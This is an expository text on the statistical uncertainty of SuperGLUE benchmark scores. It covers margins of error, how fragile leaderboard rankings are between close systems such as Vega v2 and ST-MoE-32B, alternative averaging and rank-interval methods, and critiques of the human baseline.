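The 95% margin is therefore about 0.7 points. The figures for CB and MultiRC are rough because each combines two related metrics, but moderate changes to them would barely affect the total. WSC is the largest source of error. Together, WSC and CB account for about two thirds of the variance, with fewer than 400 test examples. ReCoRD, with 10,000 examples, contributes almost none of it, so enlarging the large test sets would barely reduce the margin.

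Weaker systems' scores have larger standard errors. For BERT's score of 69.0, the same calculation gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. The 0.3-point gap between GPT-3 and BERT++ is less than half of that.

These figures leave out variation between fine-tuning runs. If each task score had a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, that alone would give the average a standard error of 0.7 points, more than a leading system's sampling error.

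### An example from 2026

*Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, a paper from January 2026, compares ordinary pretraining with a method that mixes in exercises such as restoring shuffled words. The models came in two sizes and were trained under two data conditions, which makes four comparisons per task. The SuperGLUE results have no error bars or numbers of examples, but they must come from the development sets, which have 277 examples for RTE and 104 for WSC. All eight RTE scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 277 (56.0% is 155 of them), and all eight WSC scores match whole numbers out of 104.

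The table shows the new method's score minus the score for ordinary pretraining. The margin is the 95% limit for the gap between two scores on that set, calculated without pairing.

| Task | Examples | New method minus ordinary, four comparisons | Margin | Always giving the most common answer | Scores above that |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 277 | −5.8, +2.6, +4.0, +0.8 | 8.3 | 52.7 | 2 of 8 |
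| WSC | 104 | +7.7, +10.6, +1.0, −17.3 | 13.5 | 63.5 | 0 of 8 |
| WiC | 638 | −2.2, −2.7, −1.9, +0.4 | 5.5 | about 50 | 3 of 8 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | −12.5, +2.6, −7.3, +17.3 | 2.4 | about 62 | 0 of 8 |

None of the RTE or WiC differences exceeds its margin. The largest RTE gap, 16 answers, could still be significant in a paired test, but only if the two models disagreed on no more than about 66 of the 277 examples. The paper does not report how often they disagreed. On WSC, a gain of 10.6 points is only 11 answers, and the new method scored lower in the one comparison where the difference exceeds the margin.

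On CB, which the paper scores by F1 alone, scores differ by up to 12.3 points in both directions. With 56 examples and very few neutral ones, even the largest difference would not be surprising by chance. One of the eight CB scores, 21.3, is below the 22.2 that a system would get by always choosing the most common label.

All four BoolQ differences exceed the margin, though the +2.6 only barely does. But all eight models did worse than a system that always answers yes, and the lowest score, 40.6%, is close to the 38% or so that always answering no would get. The models probably lean toward one word or the other, and the lean differs between models. If so, the same models would probably show these differences again on new questions, but the differences have little to do with reading the passage. *NLPStatTest* (Zhu, Mak and colleagues, 2020) stresses that a significant difference is not necessarily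 an important one.

On MultiRC, the new method gained 4.7 and 4.4 points in two comparisons. Both gains exceed the margin of about 2 points that would apply if the 4,848 answer options were independent, but the true margin is wider because options for the same question depend on each other. Always answering "false" would score about 53%, based on the average for the whole dataset, and no model beat that by more than about a point.

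The paper attributes the mixed results to a tension between learning the structure of language and memorising facts. That could be true, but chance and answer preferences explain most of the pattern without it. Across the six tasks, the new method scored higher in 14 of 24 comparisons, about what coin tosses would give. Among 24 comparisons, about one should exceed a 95% margin by chance.

The researchers acknowledge that they trained each model only once, but argue that consistent gains across sizes and data conditions make up for it. That is reasonable for their main test, a set of grammar questions called BLiMP, where the new method scored 1.6 to 2.8 points higher in all four comparisons. It is not reasonable for SuperGLUE, where the new method scored higher in some comparisons and lower in others.

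### Gaps that are too large to be chance

Many of the differences in earlier sections are far too large for sampling error to explain. GPT-3 trailed BERT by 20.1 points on WiC, where the margin for a difference is 3.6 points. It led BERT by 21.4 points on COPA, where the margin is 4.6. Even on the small WSC test set, GPT-3's lead of 15.8 points is well over the margin of about 10. The rise in the SuperGLUE score from BERT's 69.0 to T5's 89.3 is more than 20 times the combined standard error.

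A gap of 10 points is many times the margin on the RTE and WiC test sets, but it can fall within the margin on the CB and WSC development sets. The margin is 13 points on the CB development set for two systems that score around 85%, and nearly 12 points on the WSC development set for two systems that score around 75%. A gap of 20 points exceeds the margin for accuracy on every SuperGLUE set, although on RTE one failed training run could produce a gap of that size.

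## Ranking systems by their scores

The SuperGLUE leaderboard ranks systems by score, so a lead of 0.1 points earns a higher place just as a lead of 10 does. In 2019 the gaps between leading systems were so large that this hardly mattered. By 2022 the top systems were much closer together, and their order depended on a few answers and on how the benchmark combines its tasks.

### From 71.5 to 91.3

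The table lists systems that held the highest score, starting with the strongest baseline in the SuperGLUE paper.

| Date | System | Developer | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BERT++ | SuperGLUE team | 71.5 | – |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 84.6 | 13.1 |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 88.9, later 89.3 | 4.3 |
| By May 2021 | DeBERTa | Microsoft | 90.3 | 1.0 |
| July 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 | Baidu | 90.6 | 0.3 |
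| By February 2022 | Turing NLR v5 | Microsoft | 90.9 | 0.3 |
| February 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | Google | 91.2 | 0.3 |
| October 2022 | Vega v2 | JD.com and universities | 91.3 | 0.1 |

T5 has two SuperGLUE scores. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the model, reports 88.9. Google later retrained it and got a higher score, according to *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021), a survey of language models for information systems researchers.

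The first two gains total 17.4 points in about five months, while the next five total 2.0 points in three years. *DeBERTa* (2020) describes the first model to pass the human baseline, and the later records were all small gains. *ERNIE 3.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) dates its model's first place to 3 July 2021. Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* announced that Turing NLR v5 had taken the lead. Each of the last four gains is smaller than the margin of about 0.7 points on a single leading system's score.

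### The top two systems

*Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes Vega v2 and reproduces the leaderboard's top ten as of 8 October 2022. Its figures for ST-MoE-32B match those in *ST-MoE* (2022), which introduced that model. Averaging the task scores gives 91.28 for Vega v2 and 91.16 for ST-MoE-32B, a gap of 0.12 points.

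| Task | Vega v2 | ST-MoE-32B | Difference | Effect on overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 90.5 | 92.4 | −1.9 | −0.24 |
| CB | 98.9 | 97.45 | +1.45 | +0.18 |
| COPA | 99.4 | 99.2 | +0.2 | +0.03 |
| MultiRC | 75.3 | 77.7 | −2.4 | −0.30 |
| ReCoRD | 94.15 | 94.75 | −0.6 | −0.08 |
| RTE | 96.0 | 93.5 | +2.5 | +0.31 |
| WiC | 77.4 | 77.7 | −0.3 | −0.04 |
| WSC | 98.6 | 96.6 | +2.0 | +0.25 |
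| **Average** | **91.28** | **91.16** | **+0.12** | |

On WSC, Vega v2 got 144 of the 146 examples right and ST-MoE-32B got 141. That three-answer difference adds 0.26 points to Vega v2's overall score (the table shows 0.25 because it uses rounded accuracies), more than twice its lead over ST-MoE-32B. If Vega v2 had also got 141 right, it would have averaged 91.02 and come second. Even two fewer right answers would have put it second.

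Vega v2's lead of three answers over ST-MoE-32B is weak evidence that it is better at WSC. In the case most favourable to Vega v2, it got everything right that ST-MoE-32B did, plus three more, and even then McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25.

Vega v2's leads on CB and COPA are just as small, at three answers and one. Together with its lead on WSC, they total seven answers and add 0.46 points to its overall score. Its 75-answer lead on RTE adds only 0.31 points, because RTE has 3,000 test examples. Of Vega v2's four leads, only the one on RTE is clearly too large to be chance. ST-MoE-32B has a similarly clear lead on BoolQ, where it got roughly 62 more answers right. If the two systems' errors were independent, the 95% margin on the gap between their overall scores would be about 0.8 points. Pairing their answers would narrow that margin, but probably not to 0.12 points, the size of the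 gap.

Zhong and colleagues say that Vega v2 set the best result on four tasks, and they credit their training methods. On CB it tied with ERNIE 3.0, and it led the next system by one answer on COPA and two on WSC. Only the RTE record is solid, with a lead of 57 answers.

It is unclear whether the team followed SuperGLUE's rules in getting that RTE score. For tasks with more training data, including RTE, it used what it calls transductive fine-tuning, in which the model labels a set of data, trains on those labels along with the original data, and repeats the process. The team presents this as a way to deal with differences between the training and test sets. "Transductive" usually means that a method learns from the unlabelled test inputs, which SuperGLUE's rules forbid, but the team doesn't say which data the model labelled.

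Variation between training runs is also larger than the gap between the top systems. *ST-MoE* reports development scores for smaller models with spreads of 0.18 to 0.33 points around the average. It also compares a sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, with an ordinary one that needs about the same amount of computation. The sparse model did better on every SuperGLUE task except CB and WSC, and the paper takes this as support for the idea that sparse models overfit small training sets. But the sparse model was behind by only one answer on CB's development set and two on WSC's, which is hardly evidence of overfitting, though overfitting may well be a problem for such models.

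### Choosing other tasks

SuperGLUE's eight tasks came from about 30 proposals, and a different selection could have produced a different winner. Leaving out any one of CB, RTE or WSC would put ST-MoE-32B ahead of Vega v2. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, the published scores give Vega v2 the higher average on 38 and ST-MoE-32B on 30, with ties on the other two.

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, did this on a larger scale. They took 55 models from an earlier study, mostly variants of the transformer (the design behind nearly all modern language models) that differ in details such as how they scale their internal values. For every possible subset of SuperGLUE's tasks, they averaged each model's scores and ranked all 55. They then counted the different orderings of the top-ranked models.

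Across the 70 four-task subsets of SuperGLUE, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways. Two people who ranked these models on different halves of the benchmark would be very unlikely to get the same top three in the same order.

Dehghani and colleagues call this task selection bias. They argue that a method can look superior because it suits the tasks researchers happen to have adopted, and that research then drifts toward similar methods. The SuperGLUE result supports their claim about rankings, but it probably exaggerates the effect for very different systems. Many of the 55 models were closely related, so small differences could easily reorder them. Only six of the 55 came first on any set of four tasks. Vega v2 beats BERT++ on all eight tasks, so no choice of tasks would put BERT++ ahead.

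When systems have close scores, the choice of tasks can affect their ranking, so a team that reports only part of the suite should choose its tasks before seeing any results and explain why it chose them.

### Other ways to average

The SuperGLUE score is an arithmetic mean, so a point gained on one task makes up for a point lost on another. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) argue for the geometric or harmonic mean instead, both of which penalise uneven results. The geometric mean of n scores is the n-th root of their product, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of 1/score. For scores of 60 and 100, the arithmetic mean is 80, the geometric mean is 77.5 and the harmonic mean is 75.

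They recalculated the leaderboard as of May 2021 and found that the human baseline moved from third place to first:

| | Published score | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.8 | 88.73 | 87.96 |
| DeBERTa | 90.3 | 87.60 | 86.89 |
| T5 + Meena | 90.2 | 87.10 | 86.42 |

Shavrina and Malykh conclude that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE. However, their new means cover ten columns, the eight scored tasks and the two diagnostic sets, while the published scores cover only the tasks. People scored much higher than DeBERTa on the AX-b diagnostic (76.6 to 66.7). With the diagnostics included, people lead even on the ordinary arithmetic mean (89.4 to 88.3). Without them, DeBERTa stays ahead on the geometric mean (89.9 to 89.1) and the harmonic mean (89.5 to 88.3). The change in order therefore comes from adding the diagnostics and has little to do with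 the choice of mean.

The choice of mean can still matter when two systems are nearly level, as Vega v2 and ST-MoE-32B are.

| Method, eight tasks | Vega v2 | ST-MoE-32B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 91.28 | 91.16 | Vega v2 |
| Geometric mean | 90.80 | 90.79 | Vega v2, barely |
| Harmonic mean | 90.29 | 90.39 | ST-MoE-32B |
| Sum of places among the top five (lower is better) | 21.5 | 18 | ST-MoE-32B |

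The harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores, so it favours ST-MoE-32B, which leads by 2.4 points on MultiRC, the task with the lowest scores of the eight.

The last row uses order of finish, an approach that Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, borrow from voting theory. They treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems. The ideal result, called the Kemeny consensus, is the overall order that disagrees with the tasks' rankings on the fewest pairs of systems. Finding it can take too long when there are many systems, so they use the Borda count, which adds up each system's places. ST-MoE-32B's places among the top five are 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 and 4, which add up to 18. Tied systems each get the average of the places they cover.

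Colombo and colleagues argue that averages make little sense when tasks use different scales, because the task with the largest numbers determines the result. They also tested how well each method withstands bad data by simulating 20 systems with a known true order on 20 tasks, then reversing the order on some tasks. With plain averaging, the final ranking had more than 75% of the pairs in the wrong order after two to five tasks were reversed, depending on how far apart the systems were. With the best of the order-of-finish methods, it took 10 or 11.

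This simulation is less relevant to SuperGLUE than it may seem, because all eight task scores run from 0 to 100 and no task is designed to reverse the true order. Ranking by order of finish is also not obviously more stable than averaging scores at the top of the real leaderboard. Dropping either BoolQ or MultiRC would move Vega v2 ahead of ST-MoE-32B on the sum of places, while dropping any one of CB, RTE or WSC would reverse their order on the plain average.

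Order of finish ignores the size of a lead, so Vega v2's one extra answer on COPA counts as one place, the same as a lead of dozens of answers on RTE. It also depends on which other systems are in the table. Vega v2 and ST-MoE-32B each beat the other on four tasks, so they would tie if they were the only two systems. ST-MoE-32B comes out ahead among the top five only because Turing NLR v5, ERNIE 3.0 and PaLM (a Google model with 540 billion parameters) finish between the two on some tasks. A new entry could therefore change the order of two systems even if their scores stayed the same.

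The plain average keeps the size of each difference, and a system's score stays the same no matter which other systems are included, so readers can compare results across papers and years. Anyone can also recalculate the average from a published table. Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for other weights, and no one seems to have found one since. The main drawback is that one answer on WSC counts about 20 times as much as one answer on RTE. A different mean would not fix this, which would take more WSC examples or a reported margin of error.

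For most purposes, it makes sense to keep the plain average and report the task scores next to it. If two systems switch order under another reasonable way of combining the scores, the difference between them is probably too small to show which is better.

### What the average leaves out

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports the top five systems' results on AX-b and AX-g, the diagnostic sets that do not count toward the SuperGLUE score.

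| System | SuperGLUE score | AX-b | AX-g gender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vega v2 | 91.3 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 91.2 | 72.3 | 96.1 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 90.9 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 90.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 90.4 | 72.9 | 95.5 |

Vega v2 scored −0.4 and 100.0, almost what a system would get by always giving the same answer (0 and 100). The weakest baseline that Wang and colleagues tested, which averages the meanings of the words in the input and ignores their order, got the same two scores. Its accuracy on AX-g was 50%.

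This is hard to reconcile with Vega v2's RTE score, the best on the leaderboard. The AX-b answers should come from the same RTE model, and a model that judges entailment correctly 96% of the time should do far better than chance on other entailment examples. The team may have uploaded placeholder answers for the diagnostics, since they do not affect the ranking, or the fine-tuned model may have failed on them. Zhong and colleagues do not discuss these results, so the leaderboard's top system has no usable diagnostic scores.

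Declerck and colleagues report that the best machine beats people on six of ten SuperGLUE datasets. One of the six is AX-g, where Vega v2 beats people with a gender parity score of 100.0.

The ranking also doesn't reflect the resources a system needed to reach its score. *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020) estimates that BERT's pretraining text had 3.3 billion words, RoBERTa's 28 billion and T5's 130 billion. The rise from 69.0 to 88.9 may therefore be partly due to more text as well as better methods. The paper argues that ranking models only by final accuracy puts those that learn from little text at a disadvantage.

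Model size varies just as widely. Vega v2 has 6 billion parameters, ST-MoE-32B has 269 billion and PaLM has 540 billion. (The "32B" is the size of an ordinary model that needs a similar amount of computation.) Zhong and colleagues conclude that making models ever larger may not be cost-effective. Their comparison shows that a much smaller model can match PaLM on these tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two teams also used different training text and fine-tuning methods.

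### Reporting a ranking with intervals

A confidence interval can be put on a system's rank as well as its score. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, describe a way to do this. To find the interval for one system on one task:

1. Test the system against each of the others, separately for "better" and "worse".
2. Correct for the number of tests. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with the threshold divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.
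3. Count the systems that are significantly better (b) and significantly worse (w).
4. With M systems in total, the rank lies between b + 1 and M − w.

If your system is one of five, and one of the others is significantly better and none is significantly worse, your rank is from 2 to 5. Neuhof and Benjamini also tested the bootstrap on simulated leaderboards. When some systems were truly tied, its intervals contained the true rank only about 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their method.

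The table applies these steps to the top five SuperGLUE systems, with a threshold of 0.025 in each direction. The intervals are approximate because they come from published accuracies (exact match for MultiRC and ReCoRD) and treat the systems' errors as independent. Paired tests on the systems' individual answers would probably narrow some of the intervals.

| System | BoolQ | ReCoRD | RTE | Each of the other five tasks |
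|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vega v2 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1 | 1–5 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 1–4 | 2–4 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 1–5 | 1 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 1–5 | 2–4 | 2–5 | 1–5 |
| PaLM 540B | 1–5 | 4–5 | 2–5 | 1–5 |

Vega v2 is clearly first on RTE, and Turing NLR v5 is clearly first on ReCoRD. On CB, COPA, MultiRC, WiC and WSC, the data are not sufficient to rank any of the five systems above another.

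To combine the tasks, Neuhof and Benjamini sort a system's lower limits across tasks, sort its upper limits separately, and take a value near the end of each list. These two values form a prediction interval, which estimates where the system would rank on a new task of the same kind. The interval is 1–5 for all five systems.

Eight tasks are very few for getting a useful interval for a system's rank. If the method's error rate for the combining step is below 2/(N + 1), where N is the number of tasks, the interval covers every rank. For SuperGLUE that minimum is 2/9, or 22%. Adding the 5% error rate from the individual tasks leaves guaranteed coverage of about 73%. An error rate of 5% for the combining step would require at least 39 tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the tasks are a random sample from some larger population, but SuperGLUE's were chosen partly because BERT did badly on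 them.

Whether to treat the tasks as a sample depends on what the ranking is for. In a companion paper, *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), the same researchers compared 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, using 100 versions of the prompt. When they counted each question-prompt combination as a separate observation, each model had a single, definite rank. When they averaged each model's results within a subject and treated the 57 subjects as the observations, the intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The second method gives wider intervals because it also allows for new subjects, while the first applies only to the questions and prompts in the test.

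How to compare SuperGLUE scores depends on whether the ranking is meant to hold for new examples of the same eight tasks or for new tasks. For new examples, a system must trail Vega v2 by roughly 0.8 points for the gap to exceed the 95% margin for a single comparison. ST-MoE-32B, Turing NLR v5 and ERNIE 3.0 trail by less than that, PaLM is at about the limit at 0.9 points behind, and T5 is clearly behind at 2.0. For new tasks, the eight task differences are the observations. A paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its standard error, gives only 0.2 for Vega v2 against ST-MoE-32B, while significance at the usual threshold requires about 2.4. None of the ten pairs among the top five differs significantly after Holm's correction.

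Neuhof and Benjamini suggest screening out differences too small to matter by setting an indifference margin in advance, then testing whether one system beats another by more than that margin. Their MMLU example uses two percentage points. On SuperGLUE, the same margin would put every system from DeBERTa to Vega v2 in one group.

A ranking table should give each system's score and rank interval, the number of systems compared, and whether the interval allows for new examples or new tasks. Systems with the same interval can share a place. The SuperGLUE leaderboard publishes only accuracies and other summary scores, so teams that want paired tests have to exchange answer files or run both systems on the development sets.

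## Comparing a score with the human baseline

The SuperGLUE leaderboard includes a human baseline of 89.8, which had fallen to eighth place by 2023. This baseline averages eight estimates that several teams made in different ways, so a small lead over it means less than it seems to.

### How the 89.8 was assembled

Wang and colleagues took the human figures for WiC, MultiRC, RTE and ReCoRD from earlier papers. For BoolQ, CB, COPA and WSC, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

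Each worker received brief instructions and practiced on up to 30 examples, with the correct answer available after each one. To qualify for the test, a worker had to complete at least five practice examples and do at least as well as the median worker, a rule that would have excluded up to half the workers. The team randomly chose 100 test examples per task, except on WSC, where it used all 146. Five qualified workers answered each example, and the team counted the majority answer.

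On CB, workers rated the speaker's certainty on a seven-point scale, and the team converted the ratings into the three labels. The workers practiced on passages that the original raters had disagreed about, which the benchmark leaves out, so the practice was generally harder than the test.

The RTE figure comes from Nangia and Bowman, who also took the majority answer of five workers, but on 500 test examples. Workers needed only 65% on the practice examples to qualify, and the platform could not stop them from changing their answers after seeing the correct ones.

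For WiC, four people each judged 100 test pairs, and two of them had 50 pairs in common. According to *WiC* (2018), they scored 79%, 79%, 80% and 82%, and the human figure is the average, 80%. Declerck and colleagues describe how the other two figures were obtained.

| Task | Human score | Test examples judged | Who answered | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 100 | Majority of five crowdworkers | $23.75 |
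| CB (F1 / accuracy) | 95.8 / 98.9 | 100 | Majority of five crowdworkers | $23.75 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 100 | Majority of five crowdworkers | $23.75 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 146 (all) | Majority of five crowdworkers | $23.75 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 500 | Majority of five crowdworkers | $17 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 350 | Average of four individuals | Unknown |
| MultiRC (F1a / exact match) | 81.8 / 51.9 | Part of the test set | Majority of four native speakers | Unknown |
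| ReCoRD (F1 / exact match) | 91.7 / 91.3 | 10,000 (all) | 2,257 crowdworkers | $3.60 |

The CB accuracy of 98.9% cannot come from exactly 100 examples. It fits one mistake in about 90, as does the F1 of 95.8 if that mistake involved the rare neutral label. The team may have dropped some examples, perhaps because the votes were tied.

### DeBERTa passes the baseline

Microsoft's DeBERTa was the first system to score above the human baseline. A single model scored 89.9 at the end of December 2020, and an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, had reached 90.3 by 6 January 2021. Google's T5 + Meena was also above the baseline by then, with 90.2.

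Microsoft announced that DeBERTa had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Microsoft added in the same announcement that the model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding, because people can use what they know from other tasks to solve a new one with few or no examples. DeBERTa, by contrast, had trained on each task's own examples.

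Stanford HAI's *Introduction to the 2021 AI Index Report* (2021) pointed out that a higher average did not mean that AI systems had passed people on every task, and suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need harder tests. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that Sam Bowman, one of SuperGLUE's creators, saw no reason to expect the suite to detect much further progress. The record rose by only one more point after that.

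The task scores in *DeBERTa* show where the lead came from. In this table, each task with two metrics has their average.

| Task | DeBERTa ensemble | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 90.4 | 89.0 | +1.4 |
| CB | 96.65 | 97.35 | −0.7 |
| COPA | 98.4 | 100.0 | −1.6 |
| MultiRC | 75.95 | 66.85 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | 94.3 | 91.5 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.2 | 93.6 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 77.5 | 80.0 | −2.5 |
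| WSC | 95.9 | 100.0 | −4.1 |
| **SuperGLUE score** | **90.3** | **89.8** | **+0.5** |

People scored higher than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's overall lead depended on MultiRC, without which people would have led by 0.7 points. The human score on MultiRC is hard to interpret because it covers only part of the test set and some of the labels are wrong.

### The 2023 critique

Declerck and colleagues argue that claims of superhuman performance on SuperGLUE and similar benchmarks lack a proper basis. Some of their objections to the human baseline are stronger than others.

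People and systems answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, the human score comes from 3% of the test set, while each system answered all of it. A random sample does not favour either side on average, so this difference mostly makes the comparison noisier, though it also rules out a paired test.

The human figures also combine answers in different ways. A majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. If five people were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 94% of the time. The human figure for WiC is an average of individual scores, so a majority vote might have made it much higher. The real gain would be smaller than 14 points, because people tend to get the same examples wrong, but a gain of 4 points would have raised the overall human baseline to 90.3 and erased DeBERTa's lead.

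Pay for the human baseline workers ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that the SuperGLUE team ran itself. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may partly explain why people trailed the best systems on ReCoRD. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by repeating the task at a higher rate. Pay cannot explain all the differences between human scores, since workers on the same average rate scored 100% on COPA and 89% on BoolQ.

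Benchmark papers often leave out how many annotators took part, where they came from and what instructions they had. This is less of a problem for the figures that the SuperGLUE team collected, because Wang and colleagues print their instructions and Nangia and Bowman put theirs online, though neither team describes the workers' backgrounds.

The most serious objection is that some of the labels are wrong. In one BoolQ example, the passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the label is yes. In a MultiRC example about what changes an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled true and "The object's mass" is labeled false. A sensible reader would treat these two answers alike and lose the exact-match point for the whole question.

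Wrong labels can lower human scores more than system scores, because a fine-tuned system can learn a dataset's labelling habits from thousands of training examples, while a worker who has seen 30 cannot. It is unclear how many points people lost this way. Declerck and colleagues do not estimate how many labels are wrong, and their examples presumably come from the training and development sets, since the test labels are private.

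Some of the labels they dispute are defensible. They argue that the label "contradiction" is doubtful when a CB speaker does not think something should be abolished, because this does not show that it shouldn't be. But CB asks what the speaker believes, and by that standard the label is right.

### Where the critique differs from the original papers

Several details in the critique do not match the papers it describes:

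- The main text says that people judged 100 examples on each task that the SuperGLUE team ran. The appendix gives 146 for WSC, which agrees with the SuperGLUE paper.
- It counts 300 WiC examples. Four sets of 100 with 50 examples in common make 350.
- It treats the human MultiRC figure as covering the whole test set, but Wang and colleagues say that it comes from a subset of theirs.
- It says that people had an 18.2% error rate on MultiRC. That is 100 minus their F1 of 81.8, and F1 is not the share of correct answers.

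None of this changes the main argument. Declerck and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot claim people are still better than systems without results from a properly designed comparison.

### How uncertain the human score is

The formulas for a model's margin of error also apply to human scores. On BoolQ, the crowdworkers' majority answer was right on 89 of 100 examples, so the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 94%. The five leading systems of 2022 scored between 90.5% and 92.4%, inside that range, so their scores do not show that they were better at BoolQ than the crowdworkers. On RTE, with 500 examples, the interval is 91% to 95%.

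The human score across all eight tasks has a standard error of very roughly 0.6 points, or a 95% margin of about 1.2. BoolQ alone accounts for around two fifths of the variance. A leading system's score also has a margin of about 0.7 points, so the system would need to lead by roughly 1.4 points to make sampling error an unlikely explanation. DeBERTa led by 0.5 points, while Vega v2, the highest entry on the leaderboard, led by 1.5, which is only just enough.

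These margins cover only the choice of test examples. Different workers, better instructions or another voting rule could change the human score by more than that. Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers scored 66.4 on GLUE's task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, while linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 in an earlier study (Matthews correlation, times 100). Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative partly for this reason.

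### What 100% on COPA means

On COPA, the majority of five workers chose the labelled answer on all 100 sampled questions. This is compatible with such a group having a true accuracy of 96% or more, and the individual workers may have done worse. If each worker were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time and have about a 42% chance of getting all 100 right.

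COPA's creators had also removed the questions that their two raters disagreed on, which built high human agreement into the test. The human score of 100% therefore shows that people readily agree on the answers to the remaining questions, not that they never make mistakes about cause and effect.

The human baseline is 100% on COPA and WSC, so a system can at best tie with people on those tasks. To beat the human average overall, it has to outscore people on tasks where the human baseline is lower.

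### What 80% on WiC means

The labels in WiC follow dictionary senses, but the four annotators behind the 80% human baseline had no access to the dictionaries. They had to guess which uses the editors counted as the same sense, so their score does not mean that people misunderstand a fifth of the words they read.

The two annotators who shared 50 pairs agreed on 80% of them. If each had been wrong on a random fifth of the pairs, they would have agreed on only about 68%. Fifty pairs are too few to be sure, but the difference suggests that readers partly share a view of word meaning that differs from the dictionary's.

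Declerck and colleagues tried six WiC pairs on 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen. One pair was "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", which the dataset labels as the same meaning. Seventeen people said the meanings were different, and seven agreed with the label. The majority matched the label on three of the six pairs, and only 52% of individual votes matched. The pairs were not a random sample (three also appear in the critique's list of problem cases), so the results are weak evidence about WiC as a whole. They do show that most of a group of specialists can disagree with a label.

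A system could beat the 80% human score on WiC by having the dictionary, without understanding words better than people do. *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) reports that looking up the sentences in WordNet answers about half of the test pairs, and that guessing on the rest brings the total to 76.1%. SuperGLUE's rules forbid this, but the result shows that 80% is a limit only for readers without the dictionary.

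The human score also depends on the source of the sentences. *XL-WiC* (2020) used the same kind of test in other languages, with 100 examples from each of eight datasets. Educated native speakers scored between 74% and 87% on seven datasets and 97% on the Farsi one.

### When annotators disagree

In the human baseline, an answer that differs from the label counts as wrong whether the person made a mistake or had a different opinion. This distinction matters most on the entailment tasks, where people can reasonably disagree about how much a text implies.

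RTE combines data from four competitions, whose creators measured how often their own annotators agreed. Nangia and Bowman list the rates as 80%, 89.2%, 87.8% and 97.0%. Trained annotators disagreed on one in five examples in the first dataset, so a crowdworker who rejects an RTE label is not necessarily careless.

Nangia and Bowman also compared people with BERT on only the examples where all five workers agreed. On these, people's RTE accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.4%, and BERT's from 70.1% to 73.0%. Across GLUE, the gap between people and BERT widened by more than three points. Nangia and Bowman suggest that unclear instructions had held people back on some tasks. But this selection also removes many examples the workers found hard, so part of the human gain is automatic.

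For CB, SuperGLUE uses only the passages on which at least 80% of raters agreed, so the human accuracy of 98.9% mostly shows that new readers agree with the original raters where those raters already agreed with each other. No single label would be fair to either people or systems on the discarded passages.

Declerck and colleagues cite several studies that found inherent disagreement in entailment judgements, and argue that benchmarks should score answers against the views of different groups of annotators. Some researchers have begun to model this kind of disagreement. *Funzac at CoMeDi Shared Task* (2025) describes an entry in a contest on annotator disagreement about word meaning in context. One of the contest's two tasks had about 82,000 training examples in seven languages.

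### Checking the labels again

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) rechecked parts of fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several strong models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous or badly written.

The 200 Winograd questions checked had no wrong labels, and only five were bad questions. The models made an average of 16.6 errors before the clean-up and 15.0 after it, so about 90% of the errors were real model mistakes. On SVAMP, a set of school maths problems, about three quarters of the errors came from bad questions or labels.

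These questions come from the original Winograd challenge, not from the fiction passages in SuperGLUE's WSC test set, so the result supports the perfect human score on WSC only indirectly. The method also misses any bad question where every model's answer happens to match the label, so five is a minimum.

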